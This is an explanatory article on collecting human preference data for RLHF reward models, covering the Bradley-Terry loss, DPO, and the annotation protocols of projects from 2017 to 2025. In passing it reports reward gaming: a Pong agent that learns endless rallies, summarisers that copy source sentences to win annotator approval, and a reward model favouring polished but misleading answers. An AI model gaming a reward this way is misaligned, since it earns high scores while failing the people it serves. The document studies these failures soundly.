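# Collecting human feedback for reward models: protocols, annotator variation and shared benchmarks

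## How human judgments become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, called the policy, on people's judgments of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula written by the system's designer gives each action a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model, which is trained on judgments collected beforehand from people called annotators. The reward model takes any output of the policy and returns a score that stands in for human judgment.

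The method began with simulated robots and video games, because a formula for the reward is often hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which it is unclear what a designer should measure. Formulas that look sound can also fail. Some agents have learned to leave a game early because leaving avoids negative rewards. Designers can use demonstrations instead, but these require somebody who can do the task well, whereas people can often judge a performance that they could not give. Language models raise the same difficulty, because nobody has a formula for an engaging story or a tactful reply.

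### The pipeline

The standard sequence for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. People first write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing a text. Designers then assemble prompts, which are requests of the kind users make, and the model produces two or more outputs for each. Annotators say which output is better, and a reward model trains on their judgments. Finally, the language model generates outputs for a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards outputs that scored well. In robotics and games, annotators compare stretches of behaviour, and the other steps are much the same.

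No person looks at the outputs in that final stage, which is where the method saves labour. It is also where errors in the reward model do their damage, because training will find outputs that score well and that people would dislike. Designers therefore add a brake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, state the usual objective, which in words is:

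average reward − β × (distance of the policy from the model it started as)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. A reward model can also be used without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score.

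Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets people test the reward model on its own.

### What one record holds, and what training uses

The record below is invented, but its format and processing follow *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each comparison. They either rated their preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid, and they justified the choice in a sentence or two.

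| Part of the record | Invented content | What a standard reward model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord who ignores emails | The full text |
| Response 1 | Three sympathetic sentences and advice to see a lawyer | The full text, marked "rejected" |
| Response 2 | A step-by-step procedure with a draft letter, and one wrong deadline | The full text, marked "chosen" |
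| Five scores | +2, +2, +1, −1, −2 | The direction only |
| Written reasons | "I could send this today"; "the deadline is wrong" | Nothing |
| Annotators | Five identifiers, with country and occupation | Nothing |

Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, here +2, +2 and +1, and discard the others as outliers. The three average 1.67, which rounds to +2. The five annotators had split three to two, but the remaining three agree, and the score from the annotator who noticed the wrong deadline has probably been discarded. Wang and colleagues discard the whole item if any annotator marks neither response as valid, or if the three closest scores lie more than two points apart. Items that average out at zero stay in the public dataset, but the reward model does not train on them.

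The +2 then becomes just a pair of labels, "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the most common practice even where annotators have graded the strength of their preferences. For Llama 2, Meta tried using these grades by requiring a wider gap in scores where the preference was stronger. It dropped this margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns at scale. The grades therefore have some value, though perhaps less than the effort of collecting them would suggest.

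### From comparisons to scores

Annotators supply choices, and the policy needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference d between their scores:

d = score of A − score of B

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher than B, A's chance is about 73%. The formula can also convert preference rates into score differences. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

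The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer now produces a single number in place of the next word. Training feeds it both outputs of a pair and computes a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

When the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the annotator's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. When it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which raises the scores of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. Lambert reports that practitioners mostly go through the data only once, because more passes lead the model to memorise it.

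| Score difference, A − B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B | Average loss if 70% chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.949 |

The last column shows why the treatment of disagreement matters. If training uses every individual vote, the average loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85, which corresponds to the 70/30 split. If the votes are first reduced to a majority label, training uses only "A chosen". The third column then applies, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Other pairs in the data limit the scores to some extent, but the pair's own label is the same whether the vote was narrow or unanimous.

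### What the method takes for granted

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions in this procedure: the annotator has a preference, the question captures it, and pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) had already traced similar premises through economics and control engineering. In control engineering, a reward is a fixed fact about a situation, but preferences drift, sometimes during a single long labelling session.

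In the deposit example, an annotator who has never rented a home may have no view on which answer is better but must give one anyway. Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random answers. An annotator may also have a firm preference, but about something other than what the designers meant. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Someone who always reads it as "supportive" will pick Response 1 every time, so a consistency check will not reveal the misunderstanding.

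Pooling annotators' judgments can also hide why they disagree. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of zero, whether they were all indifferent and guessed or half strongly preferred one response and half the other. A policy trained on the scores will treat the two cases alike.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested these assumptions on two existing datasets and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that a label can depend heavily on which annotators are kept. It is weaker evidence that the people removed had no real preferences, since inconsistent people can still lean one way. Ratings of harm are also a hard case. The researchers accept that many comparisons probably satisfy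 the assumptions well enough, especially those where one output is clearly better. The assumptions fail mostly on contested and value-laden questions, where developers most want human judgment.

### "Chosen" can mean "less bad"

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can also include a separate offset that cannot be detected from the data. Scores of 2.1 for a deposit letter and 1.4 for a sonnet therefore do not show that the letter is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the loss gives no direct information on whether a response is good in absolute terms.

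If both answers to the tenant had cited an imaginary law, an annotator who couldn't reject both would still have picked one, and it would have been recorded as "chosen". Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both outputs are wrong, since one may be clearer or less wrong. But because a chosen answer can be wrong, the score shouldn't be read as approval.

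Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show that this mistake can make best-of-N sampling less safe as N grows, even though there are more candidates to choose from. In their experiments, the number of cases in which the winning answer was unacceptable more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let annotators reject every candidate and to fix the score of that option at zero, so that a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt". Combined with a rule for withholding answers that fall short, this cut the failures by 70%. HelpSteer3-Preference collects much the same information through its "neither response is valid" option, but removes it during cleaning.

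### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, uses the same chosen and rejected pairs and trains the policy on them directly. The idea rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert works through in full. Given a reward and the brake described above, the best possible policy has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward that any policy implies:

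implied reward = β × ln(policy's probability of the output / starting model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for two outputs to the same prompt, so it cancels when one implied reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference replaces the score difference d in the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, then d is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 73% and the loss is 0.31, as before.

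DPO thus keeps the Bradley-Terry model and all its assumptions about what a comparison means. It is simpler to run than reinforcement learning and needs less compute, and developers have used it to train many well-known models. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of outputs, often written by other models, whereas reinforcement learning scores the policy's current outputs. DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further, and it is unclear which outputs become more likely as a result. Lambert judges that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, and that the choice of data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

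### AI labels and automatic checks

The loss does not require the labels to come from people. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers now often reward correctness directly, without annotators or a model of their preferences. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Wang and colleagues illustrate its limit with a story, whose pace and plot no program can verify.

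A language model can act as the judge for such outputs. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early example, a model picks the better of two outputs according to a written principle, and training then proceeds as usual. A newer variant gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt, such as whether a reply names exactly five artefacts. AI judges are appealing because they are much cheaper. Lambert's prices for 2026 are a dollar or more for a human comparison, sometimes above ten, and less than a cent for an AI comparison.

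Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but not a shared bias, such as models' known preference for their own writing. The rule is a practitioner's summary, though, and human annotators also share biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers.

A mixture of human and AI labels may do better than either alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling under human guidance matched a trusted set of labels on 87% of objective items and 77% of subjective ones, more than either AI alone or people working without AI help. The trusted labels came from humans, so people still supplied the standard of correctness. Another approach sends each comparison to a person or an AI, depending on which suits it better. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes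 one such method, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels and uses the predictions to pick a mixture. Its experiments cover reward models and best-of-N sampling, but leave open whether the gains carry over to a policy trained with the resulting reward model.

Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. The leading laboratories still pay for human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage. This suggests that they find it useful, but they do not publish the comparison that would prove it or say what share of their labels is human. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all the human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

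## The protocols that major projects have used

Most of what outsiders know about collecting preference data comes from seven projects that ran between 2017 and 2025. The models from before 2025 are obsolete, but the protocols still matter because later developers have published little to replace them.

### Video clips, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips. Contractors for OpenAI and DeepMind watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the one "in which better things happen". They could also click "tie" or "can't tell". With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was no longer true.

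The instructions were brief. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, annotators checked first which robot had moved further to the right and then, if the two were level, which was higher. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500. The human time per task ranged from half an hour to five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

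A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, which pulled their scores together in training. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which capped the predicted chance of any choice at 95% and limited the damage from a single mistaken click.

The paper gives no screening procedure, number of contractors or agreement rate. Christiano and colleagues labelled some tasks themselves, including the best-known one, in which the simulated robot Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The missing agreement rate matters less here than it would for language, because most of these tasks had a true score to check the trained agent against. On most games, human labels worked about as well as labels from a simulated annotator, or slightly worse, and the paper suggests inconsistency between contractors as one reason for the shortfall.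 On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked clearly better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which produced a more useful reward than the official formula.

The experiments also showed why feedback collection has to continue during training. When all the labels came from the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

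### Hired annotators and researchers disagree, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Showing four at once let annotators compare more outputs for each long article they read. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found it hard to tell from these which annotators were working well.

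Scale screened the freelance annotators. A few trusted annotators first labelled many items, and the ones several of them agreed on became gold items. Scale mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The written instructions were a few lines long and came with 50 to 100 worked examples.

Five different annotators answered 5% of the items. Afterwards, two of the authors labelled a sample of 100 of these, which gave the following rates of picking the same output out of four:

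| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a hired annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text contradicts the appendix by giving 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and annotators. In both versions, hired annotators and authors agreed less than half the time.

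The last row shows that hiring better annotators could improve agreement only so far. Ziegler and colleagues had designed the task and were trying to answer consistently, yet they still disagreed with one another on nearly four items in ten. Many outputs were close in quality. Others had different faults, such as when one summary was accurate but incomplete and another was complete but clumsy, and the instructions did not specify which fault was worse. They suggest asking annotators instead to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who name different problems may still agree that both problems exist.

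A separate problem is that the hired annotators and the researchers seemed to judge summaries by different standards. On Reddit summaries, the annotators agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The figures for agreement with the researchers have a margin of error of about five points, so the table alone only hints at this difference. The trained models' behavior is stronger evidence of it. They learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries were copied. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the human-written summaries.

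Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The shortcut was sensible, since the researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Gold items would not reveal this habit if the trusted annotators shared it.

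Ziegler and colleagues fed labels into training continuously, so by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model had often already learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in batches, with time to check each batch. They also wanted annotators to be able to stop a training run. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text because annotators rated it poorly. Training continued because the researchers were asleep and nobody else could stop it.

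### Closer supervision, 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to bring annotators' judgements closer to their own. They kept the Reddit task but compared many summaries themselves before writing any instructions, and discussed disagreements with a few hired annotators. They recruited annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. During a paid trial, they sometimes told annotators immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

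In the main work, annotators read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This brings out ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Between 10% and 20% of each person's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they differed. The researchers paid by the hour, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. The public dataset has 64,832 comparisons, most judged by one person.

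On a subset that the researchers also labelled, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, and the project had selected annotators partly for agreeing with researchers, so the difference doesn't show that the annotators had become better than the researchers. Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time.

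Agreement varied widely around the averages, from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from one reader noticing things that another missed, although people who talk also tend to defer to each other.

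Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that its budget would cover more comparisons. Attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including, and removing annotators with poor agreement did not help.

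After a correction for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The researchers checked that copying did not explain the result. It is unclear how much the closer supervision contributed, because they had also moved to larger models and changed the training method.

### InstructGPT's screening test, 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed people who could judge almost any request, including offensive ones. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them from a larger pool with four measures:

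1. Candidates marked which prompts and outputs were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers compared the marks with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

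The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two and a grade of 6 on the third. They used the fourth, which has no right answer, to put together a team that covered many groups, since they could not legally hire by demographic category. They did not treat any of the cutoffs as strict, and they used their judgment to make the final choice without seeing names.

A cutoff of 75% is strict. Two years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another on only 73% of summaries, so some of them might have missed the cutoff on that task. The selected annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time once they started work.

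Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without any screening, to see whether other people would like the finished model. This group liked it at about the same rate as the screened group and agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. The screening did not, therefore, produce unusually high agreement. It may still have served its main purpose, which was to find people who notice harmful content. It also favoured people who judge as the researchers do, and so affected whose preferences the model learned.

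The instructions changed during the project. While labelling training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The results therefore measure the finished policy against a different standard from the one the reward model learned.

### From one ranking to many pairs

InstructGPT's annotators saw four to nine outputs for each prompt. They rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or followed the instruction, and then ranked the whole set. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

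A ranking of K outputs contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. Suppose an annotator puts A first, B and C level, and D last:

| Pair | Training label |
|---|---|
| A and B | A chosen |
| A and C | A chosen |
| A and D | A chosen |
| B and C | None, because the researchers dropped ties |
| B and D | B chosen |
| C and D | C chosen |

The annotator reads the prompt once and produces five usable comparisons. Picking only the best of the four, as in the 2019 project, would have produced just the first three.

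The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs carry less information than 36 separate judgments. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, whereas 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. Nearly all of those outcomes contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking rules out even if the annotator's preferences are cyclical. An annotator who misreads the prompt can also spoil all 36 labels.

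The overlap caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each output could turn up in as many as eight pairs, so one pass through the pairs amounted to eight passes through the text. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

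The model then scores each output once and uses that score in every pair that includes the output. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as one with four.

The training set had 33,207 prompts, about a fifth of them written by annotators. That gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed, depending on how many outputs each prompt had. Dataset sizes can therefore be compared only when they are all given in prompts or all in pairs. To save money, the project had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since repeated labels would have shown where people disagree.

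### Conversations with little quality control, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. Annotators held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two replies, chose one, and continued from there. In the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. They marked their preferences on an eight-point scale. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

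The annotators came from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select annotators for agreement. The core group later grew to about 30. Annotators mostly used their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", though the instructions warned them firmly against rewarding false statements. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

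Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in three batches, 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm. The first batch used the starting model, and the second used best-of-N sampling, usually with 16 candidates. For the third batch, Anthropic retrained the model about once a week for five weeks and had annotators talk to the newest version.

Researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard. The usual checks on annotators had not worked. Gold items, which have known correct answers, are hard to use when every annotator is having a different conversation. The team also tried having annotators review each other's choices, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so selecting annotators for agreement would have penalised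 them for their choice of subject.

The reward model did better than the 63% might suggest. It agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, and it scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on which people had averaged 75%. Training averages out individual annotators' slips but not the weaknesses they share. The model's most confident mistakes on that test were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. This resembles the annotators' tolerance for broken links. Bai and colleagues suggest that the worst mistake may instead have occurred because a person had written the misleading answer and the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

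They regret having red-teamers always pick the worse reply, because those conversations got worse and contained few examples of a model handling a bad request well. They advise others to have annotators choose the better reply instead.

### Llama, HelpSteer3 and what developers disclose

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected new preferences before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy drops quickly on outputs unlike those it has seen. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, because a response can be both helpful and unsafe, as with instructions for making a bomb. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), a study of how training on human preferences affects variety in a model's writing, reports that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly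 better/unsure". Meta also used public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others to help train its first reward models while its own collection was under way.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how language-model developers set values and gather data, slightly overstates the gap when it reports finding nothing in the work after Llama 2 on how Meta used its preference data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of collection, with replies from two different models for each prompt. Some prompts also have an edited reply, which ranks above the chosen one. Anthropic used edits in a similar way in 2022, when it let its Upwork annotators improve a reply and recorded the edited version as better than the original.

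NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, stands out from the earlier projects for its repeated judgments and written reasons. Lambert counts the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public releases of human preferences, but also notes that, as of 2026, no open model's human preference data and collection methods are fully public.

Commercial arrangements are part of the reason that public information about these protocols is limited. Developers usually buy preference data from specialist companies, and Lambert reports that the standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the resulting data. The supplier also carries out much of the protocol. As early as 2019, Scale was adjusting its quality checks during a project and did not normally show customers the details.

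In Lambert's account of a typical data purchase, a contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it then reports only the number of comparisons it kept, readers can't tell how many it rejected or how the instructions changed during collection.

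Developers also get feedback from the users of their products, whom they don't screen or instruct. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which is better, and many chat interfaces have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models.

### The protocols side by side

"Not reported" marks a field that the paper leaves out. A dash leaves the field open and implies nothing about the paper.

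| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | *Llama 2*, 2023 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Contractors and authors; number not reported | Scale AI; number not reported | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge; 21 answered a survey | About 40; Upwork, Scale AI | About 30 regulars and a wider pool; Mechanical Turk, Upwork | — | — |
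| Screening | Not reported | Gold items | Paid trial; speed and agreement with researchers | Four measures, two of them agreement with researchers | Spot checks of writing | — | — |
| Instructions | One or two sentences and a short guide per task | A few lines and 50–100 examples | Detailed, with examples | Detailed; helpfulness first in training | Mostly own judgment, with examples | Separate criteria for helpfulness and safety | Give reasons in a sentence or two |
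| Outputs per item | 2 clips | 4 | 2 | 4–9 | 2 per turn | 2 | 2 |
| Answer scale | Better clip | Best of four | Nine points | Ranking, plus 1–7 ratings | Eight points | Choice, with four grades | −3 to +3, no zero |
| Ties | Half a vote each | No option | Allowed; left out of agreement rates | Encouraged, then dropped | No option; weakest preferences dropped | No option; lowest grade includes "unsure" | No option; averages of zero not used in training |
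| Annotators per item | Not reported | 1; 5 for a twentieth of items | Usually 1 | Mostly 1 | 1, the person in the conversation | — | 3–5 |
| Volume | 700 per robot task; 5,500 per game | 5,000 per style task; up to 60,000 per summary task | 64,832 comparisons | 33,207 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 14 stages, by Lambert's count | Over 40,000 comparisons |
| Agreement | Not reported | 38% and 46% between annotators, out of four | 72% between annotators | 73% between annotators | 63% with researchers | — | — |

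Every project asked annotators which output was better and trained on the answer, even where it also collected ratings. Comparing two outputs per item became the norm after trials with four or more. Most of the later projects also asked how strong the preference was, though the reward model was often trained only on which output was preferred. Developers training their own policy routinely came to collect feedback on fresh outputs from the current model. A fixed public dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference cannot include fresh outputs from every user's model.

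This agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent decisions would be, because some of the projects share authors. Paul Christiano is an author of the 2017, 2019, 2020 and InstructGPT papers, and Dario Amodei is an author of the first three and Anthropic's. Some of the shared practice is habit carried from one project to the next.

There is still no standard way to handle ties, and the choice affects training. Counting a tie as half a vote for each output trains the reward model to score the two about equally. Dropping ties discards that information, and if annotators can't mark a tie, some of their labels will be guesses.

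Projects also differ in how they select annotators. OpenAI selected for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic for good writing, and neither tested its method against the other's. The evidence for strict selection by agreement is weak, because InstructGPT's unscreened group agreed more than the screened one and removing low-agreement annotators did not help in 2020. The copied summaries of 2019 give a stronger reason to talk to annotators at length about what the researchers want. The number of annotators per item depends on budget, since three opinions on one comparison cost as much as one opinion on each of three comparisons.

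The agreement rates in the last row can't be compared directly, because two people guessing would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. One conversion sets guessing at 0 and perfect agreement at 100. The hired annotators of 2019 then score 17 and 28, Anthropic's 63% becomes 26, and the figures for 2020 and InstructGPT become 44 and 45. OpenAI's researchers score just under 50 with one another in both 2019 and 2020, so the hired annotators for 2020 and InstructGPT nearly match them on this measure. The converted figures are still only a rough guide, because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where somebody was indifferent, Anthropic's figure compares annotators with researchers rather than with each other, and some projects gave people harder pairs to judge.

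## Deciding whose judgment is wanted: purpose, recruitment and instructions

OpenAI chose annotators whose judgments agreed with those of its researchers, and Anthropic chose people who wrote well. Which method is better depends on what the annotators' answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible purposes: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who know what they want but cannot read every output. Annotators should answer as they think the designers would, and designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

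When annotations serve as evidence, annotators know something that the designers do not. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's views, such as whether its members would find a phrase rude. If the annotators disagree with the designers, the designers have a reason to change their minds.

When annotators act as an authority, they settle a question on behalf of the public. Their answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think the answers are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single annotator doesn't have this authority, but a group can if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to accept the result.

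Authority is hard to find in practice. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator separately. The developer decides which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions, so the jury is not very independent. Coyne answers a similar objection by noting that governments also create agencies that then operate independently. But such agencies usually have a legal charter, while a developer who dislikes the result of a vote can reword the question and hold another vote.

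### One joke, judged for different purposes

Suppose a user wants a joke for a colleague's sixtieth birthday, and the model writes one about old people forgetting names. The designers want to know whether the joke is offensive. The table applies Coyne's analysis to this case.

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who can learn to judge as the designers do | People who know the subject, such as older office workers | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
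| How to ask | "Does this joke fit our policy on humour about age?" | "Given what you know, is this joke likely to hurt the colleague?" | "Would people here find this joke offensive?" | "Should the assistant tell jokes like this on request?" |
| Gold items | Useful, with the designers' answers | Useful if somebody knows the true answer | Misleading | Misleading |
| Agreement rates | Useful | Useful | Misleading, because people's views really differ | Misleading, for the same reason |
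| Majority label | Usually fine | Usually fine | Hides the result; keep the percentages | Possible, if the designers can defend it as fair |

Suppose 40 of 100 annotators find a joke offensive. If they were asked to apply a company policy that allows the joke, those 40 made a mistake. But if the purpose was to learn the public's views, the 40% who object are part of the result, and a majority label of "not offensive" would discard that information.

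For a question of fact, a majority vote is useful because independent errors tend to cancel. If five people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. The gain shrinks when people share a misconception. When annotators instead have the authority to decide how the assistant should behave, they are answering a different question, since someone can find a joke offensive and still want the assistant to tell it. Majority rule is a familiar way to settle such a vote, but it is harder to defend if the same minority loses every time.

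### When purposes conflict

Coyne mainly warns about projects that mix incompatible purposes. In an invented example, designers recruit a representative sample of 100 people to learn what the public thinks of the joke. Twenty are over 60, and 15 of those find it offensive. Of the 80 younger people, 25 do. The designers think the joke is harmless, so they use it as a gold item and drop everyone who disagrees. Sixty people remain, none of whom finds the joke offensive. Only five are over 60, so the share of older people has fallen from 20% to 8%, which will also distort the results of later questions on which opinions differ by age.

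Some of these purposes can be combined. If designers want whatever the community wants, they should recruit annotators as they would to collect evidence. Annotators' judgments can also serve as evidence and carry authority at the same time. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are randomly selected citizens.

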